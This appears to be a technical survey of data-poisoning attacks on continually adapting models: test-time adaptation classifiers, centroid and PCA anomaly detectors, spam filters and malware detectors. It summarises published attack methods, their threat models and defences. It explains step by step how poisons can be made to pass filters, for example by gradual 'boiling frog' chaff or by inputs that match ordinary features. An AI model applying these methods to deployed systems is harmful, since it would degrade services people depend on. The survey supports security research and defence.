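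The switch requires training data, which Li and Shelhamer used to retrain the last layer before deployment. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed at 93.9% with retraining but dropped to 89.3% without it.

On the house-number mixture, Tent with sigmoids had an accuracy of 85.1%. Its AUROC was 83.0%, compared with 80.6% for the unadapted sigmoid model, so adaptation improved detection without any filter. With CIFAR-100-C as the unknown data, Tent with sigmoids had practically the same AUROC as UniEnt and slightly higher accuracy. However, the choice of score mattered a lot. On the house-number mixture, the best threshold on maximum probability gave a mixed accuracy of 74.8%, but the best threshold on entropy gave only 61.4%. Sigmoids also did not prevent Tent's collapse on ImageNet-C. With half the stream unknown, accuracy fell from 15.1% to 7.0%, and the AUROC was 45.2%.

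CoTTA, an earlier method with no filter for unknown classes, is further evidence that adaptation does not have to harm detection. It learns from predictions averaged over altered versions of each image and over past versions of the model, rather than by minimising entropy. On the same mixture, without resets, Zhao and colleagues measured 85.8% accuracy and 85.9% AUROC, and Hu and colleagues got nearly identical results. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, however, both groups found that CoTTA lowered the AUROC of a ResNet-50.

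### How far the results carry

Li and Shelhamer did not run every method in its best configuration. They used batch normalisation for SAR in the main tests, which SAR's creators discourage, so that all methods had the same network. They built UniEnt on Tent, but Zhao and colleagues found that building it on EATA raised detection AUROC from 92.3% to 97.2% with the same accuracy. The benchmark also omits the newer designs ROSETTA, UAPA, DOCO and TALOR. Its shifts are all synthetic except for ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and toys and so also differs from changes such as snow on a road.

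Later comparisons cover some of the newer designs, but the groups that ran them were also proposing their own methods. Their results for older methods sometimes differ. On the house-number mixture, Zhao and colleagues reported an AUROC of 84.3% for EATA, and Hu and colleagues reported 55.4%. The groups used different batch sizes, but it is unclear whether this explains the 29-point gap. Small differences between filters in any one paper therefore deserve little weight.

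The conflict between classification and detection is better supported than any ranking of methods. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) also reports that existing methods did well at only one of the two when tested on CIFAR-10-C. STAMP and RoTTA, another method that aims for stable learning, had high accuracy but lower AUROC, while UniEnt had high AUROC but lower accuracy. The paper claims that its own method improves both.

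Even the newer designs perform poorly when a stream lacks variety. Hu and colleagues tested a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet-C with only one class in each batch. Tent lowered accuracy from 22.1% without adaptation to 14.9%. Their own method, UAPA, had the best accuracy at 23.3%, only 1.2 points above the unadapted model. It also accepted about 95% of the unknown images at the threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones.

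## How far bad data can move a model that keeps learning

The unknown images in those tests were not chosen to get past the filters. An attacker who knows the filter can send only inputs that it accepts, each of which changes the model a little. It is hard to calculate how far such inputs can move a neural network, but for one very simple learner we can work it out with a few lines of algebra.

The learner keeps a centre $c$, the average of the data in its memory, and a fixed acceptance radius $r$. If a new input $x$ lies within distance $r$ of the centre, the learner accepts it and updates the centre. Otherwise, it ignores the input. The centre serves as both model and detector, and the learner always follows the simple proposal of learning only from accepted inputs. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) reports that such detectors are common in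 computer security, for example in systems that look for break-ins in network traffic.

### Dragging the centre

Suppose an attacker wants the learner to accept a target outside the radius. The best input is the point where the line from the centre to the target crosses the boundary. When the learner accepts it, the centre and the boundary both move towards the target, so the next input can lie slightly closer to the target.

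With a fixed effective memory of $n$ points, each new input has a weight of $1/n$:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c).$$

A boundary point lies at distance $r$ from the centre, so it moves the centre by $r/n$. Moving the centre $k$ radii therefore takes $kn$ points.

If the learner keeps all its data, starting with $n$ clean points, the $j$-th attack point has a weight of only $1/(n+j)$. After $i$ attack points, the displacement in radii is

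$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+j} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right),$$

so $k$ radii take at least $n(e^k - 1)$ points. For $n = 100$, the two rules compare as follows:

| Displacement | Points needed, fixed memory | Points needed, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radii | 10 | about 11 |
| 1 radius | 100 | about 172 |
| 3 radii | 300 | about 1,909 |
| 5 radii | 500 | about 14,741 |

(The logarithm slightly overstates the displacement. The exact sum needs 1,919 points to reach three radii.)

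Kloft and Laskov credit the exponential result to Nelson and Joseph (2006), prove it in another way, and add the linear result for a fixed memory. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the same exponential bound. These results assume that the learner starts from clean data. They also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state and supplies every new point, but cannot alter what the learner has already stored.

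Barreno and colleagues also consider a learner that retrains in rounds. The average of the old data and any number of accepted points lies inside the old radius, so one retraining can't move the centre further than $r$. If the learner starts with clean data and retrains once a week, moving the centre three radii would take at least four weeks, however many points the attacker sent.

Choosing more carefully which old data to discard doesn't help much. Kloft and Laskov tried replacing the stored point closest to each new one, which should keep the stored data varied. In simulations with 100 stored points and 500 attack points, the centre still moved at a steady rate, which was faster when the data had more dimensions. With many dimensions, this rule was less secure than the simple average, because the nearest stored point is then usually far from the new one and replacing it moves the centre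 a long way.

The exponential protection also matters less in practice than it appears to in the table, because real targets can lie close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a research institute and generated attacks from 20 real exploits. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary around a centre computed from 1,000 ordinary requests. By the formulas above, an attacker in full control would need 58 to 179 points if the learner had a fixed memory of 1,000 points, and 60 to 196 if it kept everything.

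The attack is harder to carry out than the formulas imply, because the attacker has to send real web requests and cannot place points wherever they like. In a test with a memory of 250 requests and the nearest-point rule, this constraint cut the attack's speed to about half of what the theory predicts for the simple average. The attacks still succeeded after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the stored points.

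### Honest change moves at the same speed

The update depends on where an input lies, not on who sent it, so each legitimate point at the boundary also moves the centre by $r/n$.

This limits how quickly the world may change. Suppose the honest data drift steadily by a distance $u$ per input, and ignore their random scatter. The centre falls behind until each update moves it as far as the data have moved, which happens when $(x-c)/n = u$. The lag is then $nu$. The learner accepts the data only if this lag is at most $r$, so the fastest drift it can follow is

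$$u = \frac{r}{n},$$

exactly the speed at which the attacker can drag it. Doubling the memory halves both speeds.

A learner that keeps all its data eventually fails to track even a slow drift. With $n = 100$ and a drift of $r/200$ per input, the lag under a fixed memory settles at half a radius. If the learner keeps everything, the lag keeps growing and exceeds the radius after about 320 inputs. From then on, the learner rejects all honest data and its centre stops moving. Kloft and Laskov raise a similar objection to the exponential result, that a learner that keeps everything can no longer adjust to change.

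Both learners adapt less well to a sudden, legitimate change than to a gradual attack. If a new camera makes every frame three radii brighter, they reject all the new frames indefinitely. An attacker who brightens the frames gradually can move a learner with a memory of 100 the same distance in 300 frames.

Barreno and colleagues describe a general tradeoff. Strong prior assumptions limit how far an attacker can move a learner, but they also reduce the influence of legitimate data.

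### An attacker who controls only part of the data

So far the attacker has supplied every input. Now suppose that the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the accepted data, and that the rest are ordinary inputs centred on the old mean. When the centre is a distance $d$ from that mean, the attacker pushes it forward by $\nu r/n$ per input on average, and the ordinary data pull it back by $(1-\nu)d/n$. The two cancel at

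$$d = r\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker with 5% of the data can hold the centre about 0.05 radii away from the old mean, and one with 20% can hold it 0.25 radii away. Sending data for longer doesn't move it past that limit. The limit doesn't depend on the memory size $n$, which is absent from the formula, but $n$ does affect how fast the centre approaches it. With $n = 100$ and $\nu = 5\%$, the centre covers 90% of the distance within 242 inputs. A larger memory reduces the random fluctuations around the limit.

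Here the ordinary data protect the model only while the learner accepts them. In the simplest case, all ordinary inputs lie exactly at the old mean. An attacker with less than half the data can never push the centre a full radius away, but one with more than half can. The learner then rejects every ordinary input, so nothing pulls the centre back and it moves at full speed without limit. The formula no longer applies at that point, so the three radii it gives for an attacker with 75% of the data is not a real limit. Real data are spread out, so the learner can start rejecting ordinary inputs earlier. If they fill a region of radius $r/2$ around the old mean, the first rejections can occur once the centre is half a radius away, which requires the attacker to control a third of the data.

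Such an attacker can also stop the learner from adapting. Suppose the honest data drift forward and the attacker keeps sending boundary points on the opposite side of the centre. The same balance of pushes shows that the learner can follow the drift only if

$$u \le (1 - 2\nu)\,\frac{r}{n}.$$

An attacker who controls 20% of the data makes the fastest drift the learner can follow 40% slower, and one who controls half the data can block adaptation completely.

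Kloft and Laskov prove the limit $\nu/(1-\nu)$ for the average displacement, measured in radii. They assume that ordinary inputs are independent draws from an unchanging distribution centred on the starting point, that all of them lie within $r$ of it, and that the learner accepts every one. An attack therefore fails on average if its target lies further than $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii outside the boundary. (One sentence in the 2012 paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

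For the 20 exploits, this gives critical shares between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, accordingly put the requirement at 5–15%, though the later paper rounds it to 5–20%. The theory predicted simulated attacks well:

| Exploit | Predicted critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the boundary | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
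| Furthest from the boundary | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

On a busy website, sending 15% of all requests would be expensive and conspicuous. On a quiet one it might take a single computer.

To deal with rejected ordinary inputs, Kloft and Laskov add a safety stop. If the learner rejects more than a share $\alpha$ of the ordinary inputs, it returns to a safe earlier state. Assuming also that the ordinary data are symmetric along the direction of the attack, the average displacement in radii is then at most

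$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\nu = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5\%$, this is 0.058, compared with 0.053 if the learner accepts all ordinary inputs. Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% a workable threshold for their web traffic. They suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until the system can reliably estimate the false-alarm rate.

The operator has to find out which rejected inputs were ordinary, usually by having somebody inspect them. A real shift in the traffic also causes false alarms, so it can trigger the stop too. The learner would then return to its old centre just when it should move.

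### Boiling the frog

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies gradual poisoning of an anomaly detector for backbone networks, the main lines that carry internet traffic between cities. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much variation falls outside them.

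An attacker who plans to flood a route can first add irregular extra traffic to it, called chaff. When the detector retrains, PCA includes the large variation on that route among the normal patterns. The later flood leaves little unexplained traffic, so the detector raises no alarm.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes tests on data from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 nodes, 15 links and 144 flows between pairs of nodes. Some simulated attackers knew nothing about the current traffic, some knew the traffic on the link where they entered the network, and some knew all of it. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. In the group's early tests, an attacker who could observe the entry link doubled the miss rate by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the route. Adding 10% raised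 the miss rate to 24%.

Adding a lot of chaff at once is conspicuous, so in the "boiling frog" version the attacker starts with a small amount and increases it every week while the detector retrains. Nelson tested weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The share of missed floods rose significantly within a few weeks on the two faster schedules, while the two slower ones took many weeks but were stealthier. In the group's early tests, growth of 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks.

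The attack works for the same reason as the attack on the centroid. Each retraining adds the previous week's chaff to the normal data, so slightly more chaff looks normal the following week. Traffic that grows by 1% a week could also come from a growing customer.

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces PCA with a more robust method called PCA-Grid and sets the alarm threshold differently. PCA is vulnerable because variance depends on squared distances. If a tenth of the readings lie ten standard deviations above the others, the variance becomes ten times as large. A robust method limits how much a few extreme readings can contribute, much as the capped loss does in changepoint detection.

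Without poisoning, the two detectors performed similarly on Abilene. With 10% chaff, ordinary PCA became much worse at telling floods from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse. ANTIDOTE also protected the flows more evenly. PCA was weakest on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, where it treated much of any added traffic as normal even before an attack.

Robust methods assume that bad data are a minority, but data from a real change are also a minority at first. A learner that uses the median of its last 100 readings as its centre would hardly respond to the first 50 readings after a lasting jump. An attacker who supplied more than half of the readings could set that median to almost any value.

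### Measuring the harm directly

Nelson also tested a defence that evaluates data by their effect on the model instead of by how unusual they are. The model was SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages users have sorted which words indicate spam. In a dictionary attack, an attacker sends emails filled with ordinary words. Once the user marks these emails as spam, the filter associates the words with spam and blocks legitimate mail.

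A small number of attack emails was enough to make a spam filter unreliable. After 101 of them were added to 10,000 normal training messages, the filter failed to recognise 18% of legitimate messages if the attack emails used words from a standard English dictionary, and 96% if they contained every possible word.

The defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), does the following for each new message:

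1. It draws small training sets of 100 messages from trusted mail and trains two filters on each, one with the new message and one without it.
2. It compares the accuracy of the two filters on another 100 messages.
3. It rejects the new message if including it lowers accuracy by unusually much, judged by the effect of 50 ordinary messages.

RONI rejected every dictionary email. When the strongest version of the attack made up 1% of the training mail, RONI raised the share of legitimate messages classified correctly from 5% to 95%. With no attack, RONI rejected about 3% of the normal training messages, which lowered accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% but raised it on spam from 80% to 87%. This suggests that some ordinary messages also did more harm than good.

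RONI worked poorly against emails designed to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid. When the attacker had guessed every word in that message, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack emails, and the filter failed to recognise 79% of the target messages. A test set can reveal harm only to messages like those it contains. For the same reason, Nelson warns that RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which can resemble older legitimate mail more than older spam. A road-sign classifier in use would also lack the labelled test images this kind of check needs.

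### What a model gains by refusing to answer

A classifier can also abstain, giving no answer when it can't be sure. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this option to prove a guarantee that holds for arbitrary test inputs. The algorithm receives labelled training examples from a distribution $P$ and unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker with full knowledge of the system may have chosen. It returns a classifier that makes few errors on the test inputs and rarely abstains on inputs from $P$.

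A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose a sign counts as legible if its contrast exceeds some fixed but unknown threshold. In the training data, the highest contrast of an illegible sign is 3.0 and the lowest contrast of a legible one is 3.1, so the threshold lies between them. A classifier that abstains in this gap and answers elsewhere never makes a mistake, whatever the attacker sends. It also rarely abstains on ordinary signs, because if many of them fell in the gap, the training data would probably have included some and the gap would be smaller. With $N$ training examples, the gap contains on average at most $2/(N+1)$ of the ordinary data, or about 0.2% for a thousand examples.

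The limit on abstentions applies only to data from $P$. If an attacker puts every test input in the gap, the classifier answers none of them. The same can happen with honest changes, such as snow that moves most signs into the gap. Abstaining on those signs avoids mistakes but does not adapt the classifier to the snow. The guarantee also requires the true rule to belong to a class of bounded complexity (a bounded VC dimension) and to remain the same for all inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the results to cases in which no rule in the class fits perfectly, but a sign that belongs to none of the known categories is a different problem.

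*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies a learner that receives inputs one at a time. Most come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can inject others. For each input, the learner predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then receives the true label. A wrong prediction always counts as an error, while an abstention counts only if the input was not injected.

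The algorithm keeps the set $F$ of all rules that agree with the labels so far. It measures how much disagreement remains by $\rho_k(F)$, the probability that the rules in $F$ can label $k$ random ordinary inputs in every possible way. For $k = 1$, this is just the chance that the remaining rules disagree about one such input. When a new input arrives, the algorithm calculates what $\rho_k$ would become under each label:

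- If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains.
- Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more disagreement.

If that prediction is wrong, $\rho_k$ drops below 60% of its previous value, so every mistake removes a large part of the remaining uncertainty. Once $\rho_k$ is small enough, the algorithm lowers $k$ by one. When $k$ reaches zero, the algorithm gives the label the remaining rules agree on, and abstains if they disagree.

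In the threshold example, if the learner must always answer, an attacker can cause a mistake every time by choosing inputs in the middle of the gap. The attacker never runs out of such inputs, because contrast can take ever finer values. Under the algorithm, each mistake at least halves the share of ordinary data in the gap. After at most 14 mistakes, that share is below one in 10,000. If the algorithm then starts abstaining in the gap, it makes no further mistakes, and it should abstain less than once on average over the next 10,000 ordinary inputs.

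The learner here updates on every injected input, but these inputs do no lasting damage because their labels are true and can only rule out wrong answers. The attacker in the centroid model had more power because that learner treated every accepted point as correct evidence.

The 2023 algorithm needs the distribution of ordinary inputs to calculate $\rho_k$. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) instead estimates such quantities from data. Its proof shows that the estimates are within 20% of the true values, which is accurate enough to decide when to abstain.

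Deep networks do not meet the conditions for these guarantees in any useful way. A large network can fit almost any labels, so for nearly every new image there are likely two versions of the network that agree on all the training data but disagree on that image. A classifier that abstained whenever this happened would hardly ever answer. The algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues also needs to find the best-fitting rule in the class, whereas ordinary training only finds a network that fits well. The sequential guarantee requires a true label after every input, but test-time adaptation receives no labels.

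## Attacks that resemble ordinary data

An attacker gains at most $r/n$ against the centroid learner with each accepted input. No such simple limit applies to neural networks that adapt at test time, so researchers have attacked these networks and measured the damage. Their experiments test the assumption that harmful inputs look unfamiliar.

Suppose a company runs one road-sign classifier for a fleet of cars. The cars send pictures to a data centre, where the classifier adapts to each batch of 200. One customer wants the classifier to fail for the others, and can submit pictures like anyone else. How much damage this customer can do depends on what else they know, and four research groups have made different assumptions about that.

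Studies of attacks on test-time adaptation differ in what they assume the attacker can access. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, assumed an insider who can read the classifier's current weights and everyone else's pictures. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, assumed an attacker who can see neither of these, nor the classifier's answers. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, assumed an attacker who knows the classifier's initial weights and sees its answers to the attacker's own pictures. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, assumed the same insider as Wu, Jia and colleagues, but without access to the true labels.

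| Study | Current weights | Other users' inputs | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Visible | Visible | Needed for damage to all users |
| Cong and colleagues | Hidden | Hidden | Not needed |
| Su and colleagues | Hidden, but the original weights are known | Hidden | Needed only for the attacker's own inputs |
| Rifat and colleagues | Visible | Visible | Not needed |

### Changing other people's predictions

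Test-time adaptation lets one customer's pictures affect another's results through the shared batch statistics, which can't happen in a classifier with fixed parameters. Wu and colleagues attacked only these statistics in most of their experiments, so the damage did not depend on the model learning anything.

The main test measured how often the attacker could make the model give a chosen wrong label to one particular picture belonging to someone else. On ImageNet-C with moderate corruption, ten malicious pictures in a batch of 200 succeeded against Tent in 98.7% of trials. CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack, with ten malicious pictures succeeding in 23.2% of trials and forty in 83.9%. The attacker can also target everyone's pictures at once, and twenty malicious pictures raised Tent's error on the other ImageNet-C pictures from 45.5% to 75.0%.

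Another version of the attack is designed to change one prediction without affecting the others. With forty malicious pictures on CIFAR-10-C, it still succeeded in more than 75% of trials, while accuracy on the other pictures fell by only about two points. An operator who monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

The insider's knowledge mattered less as the number of malicious pictures grew. On ImageNet-C with one type of noise, an attacker using five pictures succeeded against Tent in 92% of trials when they could see the rest of the batch, and in 52% when they couldn't. With ten pictures, the rates were 100% and 92%. The second rate was still 92% even when the attacker didn't know which batch would contain the target. These figures are rough, since each probably comes from only 25 trials (375 trials spread over fifteen corruptions).

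The malicious pictures so far could look like anything, so a detector might have rejected them. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried disguising them. When they allowed only changes that people can hardly see, 32 malicious pictures in a batch of 200 still brought the attack's success rate close to 100% on ImageNet-C. In another test, they made the malicious pictures look like photographs taken in snow, and the rest of the batch was snowy too. Twenty malicious pictures succeeded in 64% to 68% of trials, depending on the adaptation method, and in 72% to 84% in the equivalent test with fog. The snow disguise is hard to filter out for a road-sign classifier, because a filter that lets the classifier adapt to snow has to accept snowy pictures.

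As a defence, they mixed the statistics of the batch, $\mu_t$, with those of the training data, $\mu_s$, which the attacker cannot touch:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t.$$

With $\tau = 0.6$, any shift in the batch mean has only 40% of its former effect, whether an attacker or real snow caused it. But accuracy on ImageNet-C began to fall only above $\tau = 0.6$, so the old statistics provided some protection with almost no loss of accuracy. Combining them with the use of only training statistics in the last few layers halved the success rate of twenty malicious pictures against an ordinary network. An attacker who submitted more pictures could still succeed. Methods that adapt to each picture separately avoid the problem, but Wu and colleagues note that they are usually less accurate.

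### Attacking a service from outside

Cong and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which adaptation method the service uses and has pictures similar to its training data, but cannot see what happens to the pictures they submit. In the main experiments, the poisoned pictures arrive before any ordinary ones.

One target was TTT, a method that keeps training the network on the side task of guessing each picture's rotation. After fifty poisoned pictures, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with glass blur fell from about 64% to 30.9%. Another target was DUA, which updates only the normalisation statistics, one picture at a time. Ten poisoned pictures cut its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%.

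DUA's settings help explain why ten pictures were enough. The method gives the first picture a weight of about 10% in the statistics and lowers the weight with each later picture, down to a minimum of 0.5%. The first ten pictures together therefore determine more than half of the statistics, so an attacker who comes first has far more influence than one who comes later.

The damage does not last, however. Cong and colleagues fed DUA 500 poisoned pictures and then 500 ordinary ones with glass blur, and its accuracy on such pictures was 66.2%. With only 50 poisoned pictures beforehand, it was 66.6%. This recovery is expected, because at a weight of 0.5% each, 500 ordinary pictures replace about 92% of what the statistics contained before. Poisoned pictures replace ordinary ones in the same way, and when 500 ordinary pictures were followed by 500 poisoned ones, accuracy was 44.4%. Cong and colleagues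 describe recovery as inevitable for their attacks but point out that a temporary failure may be enough to cause an accident.

They also tested poisons scattered through the stream. When a fifth of the inputs were poisoned, Tent lost 2.9 to 11.6 points of accuracy, depending on the corruption. Several ways of cleaning up pictures before they reach the model, such as JPEG compression, did not prevent the damage to TTT. Training the original network on poisoned examples prevented it, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures and made each round of training take about 13 times as long.

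### Poisons that match ordinary features

Su and colleagues think the earlier studies overstated the danger. A service keeps its current weights on its own computers and changes them constantly, so an outsider can't normally read them. Customers don't see each other's pictures either, and an attacker is unlikely to have exclusive access to the whole stream before adaptation begins. When the researchers modified the two earlier attacks to fit these restrictions, neither did much harm to the more advanced methods.

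They then developed two stronger attacks under the same restrictions. One submits pictures about which the model is very unsure. The other submits pictures that the model confidently assigns to a wrong class. Both also require the pictures to produce ordinary features inside the network. The table shows the error on other users' pictures, on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with the attacker's inputs spread evenly over the stream:

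| Method | No attack | Strongest older attack | Poisons the model is unsure about | Poisons the model is confident about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.72% | 33.78% | 73.86% | 54.07% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 23.37% | 29.73% | 45.20% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 19.90% | 24.56% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 18.34% | 17.54% | 18.12% |

The unadapted model had an error of 43.81%. Under the worst attack in the table, EATA lost its entire advantage over that model, and Tent did much worse than it. SAR remained clearly better than the unadapted model, and the attack hardly affected CoTTA. The claim that earlier work overstated the risk therefore holds for CoTTA but not for Tent, which the new attacks damaged far more than the older ones did.

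EATA's entropy filter reduced the harm from poisoned inputs that the model was unsure about. Poisoned inputs designed to pass such a filter by getting confident predictions did more damage.

The most important result for the second premise is an ablation in which Su and colleagues ran the confident attack on EATA without requiring the poisons to produce ordinary features. The error on other users' pictures was 20.16%, slightly above the 18.03% without any attack. With the requirement, it was 45.20%. Resembling ordinary data thus made the poisons much more harmful. Tent showed the same pattern, with an error of 20.22% without the requirement and 54.07% with it.

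Their explanation is that damage carries over only between similar inputs. A poisoned input with strange features mainly changes how the model treats other strange inputs, which ordinary users don't submit, whereas one with ordinary features changes the part of the model everybody relies on. This contradicts the premise that harmful inputs look unfamiliar, and it gives attackers a reason to make their inputs look ordinary even when there is no detector.

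One exception is that poisons the model was unsure about didn't need ordinary features to harm Tent, which has no filter. They raised its error to 72.77% without the ordinary-feature requirement and 73.86% with it. Against EATA, the requirement made a difference even for these poisons, raising error from 21.93% to 29.73%.

Keeping the current weights secret provided little protection. The confident attack raised EATA's error to 45.20% without access to them, and would have raised it to 52.32% with access. Seeing the classifier's answers helped the attacker more. With only the original weights and no answers, no version of either attack raised EATA's error above 23.76%. A service might therefore be harder to poison if it returns only what its customers need, though Cong and colleagues did considerable damage to other methods without seeing any answers.

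The damage also varied by dataset. On ImageNet-C, the worst attack raised Tent's error from 63.5% to 78.0%, still below the unadapted model's 82.1%. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised the error from 60.3% to 92.1%, compared with 46.2% for the unadapted model.

Su and colleagues then added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time, again on CIFAR-10-C:

| Method | Error, unsure poisons | Error, confident poisons |
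|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation alone | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| With an entropy threshold | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| With agreement between altered versions of each picture as well | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| With a slowly moving average of past models as well | 19.8% | 20.2% |

For ten classes, the threshold accepted only predictions with a confidence of at least about 97.5%, but enough poisons still passed it to make the model worse than one that never adapts. Changing how the model learned from the accepted pictures brought the error close to its normal level. Randomly resetting some weights to their original values also helped when it was the only defence, but added nothing to the full combination.

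These results don't establish that the combination is safe. An attacker who knows that a service compares altered versions of each picture may be able to find poisons that pass the comparison. The moving average also slows adaptation to real changes. With the setting used here, it keeps 99.9% of its old value at each update, so after a lasting change it needs almost 700 updates to move halfway to the new value.

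### Attacks without true labels

Wu and colleagues' attack on all users at once relies on the true labels of the users' pictures. Rifat and colleagues object that even an insider wouldn't have these labels, because the service itself doesn't have them. When they replaced the true labels with the model's own predictions, the attack almost stopped working. They then developed an attack that needs no labels.

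Their attacker makes nearly invisible changes to 40 pictures in each batch of 200. The errors on the remaining pictures of CIFAR-10-C were as follows:

| Method | No attack | Wu's attack, true labels | Wu's attack, predicted labels | Label-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh statistics only | 20.0% | 34.1% | 21.0% | 38.9% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 33.6% | 20.7% | 38.0% |
| EATA | 23.1% | 36.8% | 24.2% | 40.2% |
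| SoTTA | 20.3% | 34.4% | 21.0% | 38.4% |

On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, the label-free attack did about as much damage as the one that used true labels. It also worked when the attacker knew the model's original weights but not its current ones. Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C was 36.0% in that case, two points lower than when the attacker knew the current weights. But the attacker could still see the other images in the batch, which Su and colleagues consider unrealistic.

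SoTTA had withstood random noise well, but here it did no better than Tent. Rifat and colleagues examined its two protections. The poisons overlapped with ordinary pictures in entropy, and most had low entropy, so a confidence threshold accepts them. The modified entropy step probably offered little protection either, because the poisons produced gradients of ordinary size, many of them small.

The first row of the table shows that recomputing the statistics without any entropy step led to as much damage as the complete methods. The poisons in this experiment probably did most of their harm through the batch statistics, and a filter that only decides which pictures enter the entropy step would not prevent that harm.

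### Replacing the mean with the median

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, tried to close this vulnerability by replacing the batch mean of each channel with the median, which a few extreme values can't move far. In the earlier broken-camera example, the noise frames lowered the mean from 1 to 0.75, but the median would stay close to 1 as long as the proper frames didn't vary much.

Values that are not extreme are a different matter. Suppose the ordinary values in a channel follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker supplies a fifth of the batch. If all the attacker's values lie above the new median $m$, then half of the batch lies below $m$ and consists entirely of ordinary pictures:

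$$0.8\,\Phi(m) = 0.5, \qquad \Phi(m) = 0.625, \qquad m \approx 0.32,$$

where $\Phi(m)$ is the share of ordinary values below $m$. The median can't move further than 0.32, however extreme the attacker's values are. But values only slightly above 0.32 are enough to move it that far, and nobody would call those unusual. To move the mean by the same amount, the attacker's values would have to average about 1.6. For poisons between 0.32 and 1.6, the median therefore moves further than the mean. It protects against outliers, and poisons that match ordinary features aren't outliers.

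Park and colleagues report that MedBN made existing adaptation methods considerably more robust to malicious inputs, and that MedBN combined with SoTTA was the most robust on all their benchmarks. Their tests came before the label-free attack, against which Rifat and colleagues report that MedBN was largely ineffective. They argue that the median makes damaging inputs harder to compute, but that an attacker can get around this.

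Even when the median resists the poisoned samples, MedBN protects only the batch normalisation statistics. It doesn't protect the scales and shifts that methods such as Tent adjust by gradient descent, so a poisoned sample that the model confidently misclassifies can still change those. MedBN also does nothing for networks without batch normalisation, though they don't have the weakness it addresses.

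### Wrong labels in malware detection

Operators of many deployed models periodically collect new labeled data and train a new version. Labels remove the danger that the model learns from its own mistakes, but the operator needs a source for them. Developers of malware detectors often take labels from antivirus programs or from services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file and see the verdicts of many antivirus programs.

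*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who manipulates the antivirus verdicts that a malware detector later learns from. Antivirus programs still rely substantially on specific byte patterns, whereas a learned detector usually judges a file by its overall characteristics. A small change to a file can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict while leaving the characteristics the detector uses almost unchanged. The attacker sees the verdicts on submitted files but knows nothing about the detector. The goal is to make the retrained detector misjudge particular files, either by passing malware as harmless or by blocking a legitimate program.

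The experiment targeted 30 malicious and 30 harmless files and tested eight detectors. Thirteen antivirus programs supplied the labels. When the training data included 100 altered copies of each target, the retrained detectors misjudged the original files in 92.1% of cases on average. With five copies of each, the figure was 56.3%. The detectors' average performance on other files fell by at most 0.15 points, so an ordinary accuracy test before release would not have revealed the attack.

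Six defences lowered the average success rate to between 82.1% and 86.7%. Most of them look for training examples that stand out, and the filtering defences removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The poisons made up 3.7% of all training data, so if the two classes were of similar size, a filter that ranked the poisons as most suspicious could have removed them all. The filters failed to remove them all because the altered files stayed close to normal ones in the features the filters examined.

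The 13 programs stood in for a real labelling service, and the attack was less successful on VirusTotal itself. Altered harmless files still received enough malicious verdicts to be labelled malicious under common thresholds. Altered malware received fewer malicious verdicts than before but did not consistently pass as harmless. The attack also assumes that developers accept publicly submitted files without further checks. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from, limiting the weight of near-identical files, and checking files on which antivirus programs disagree.

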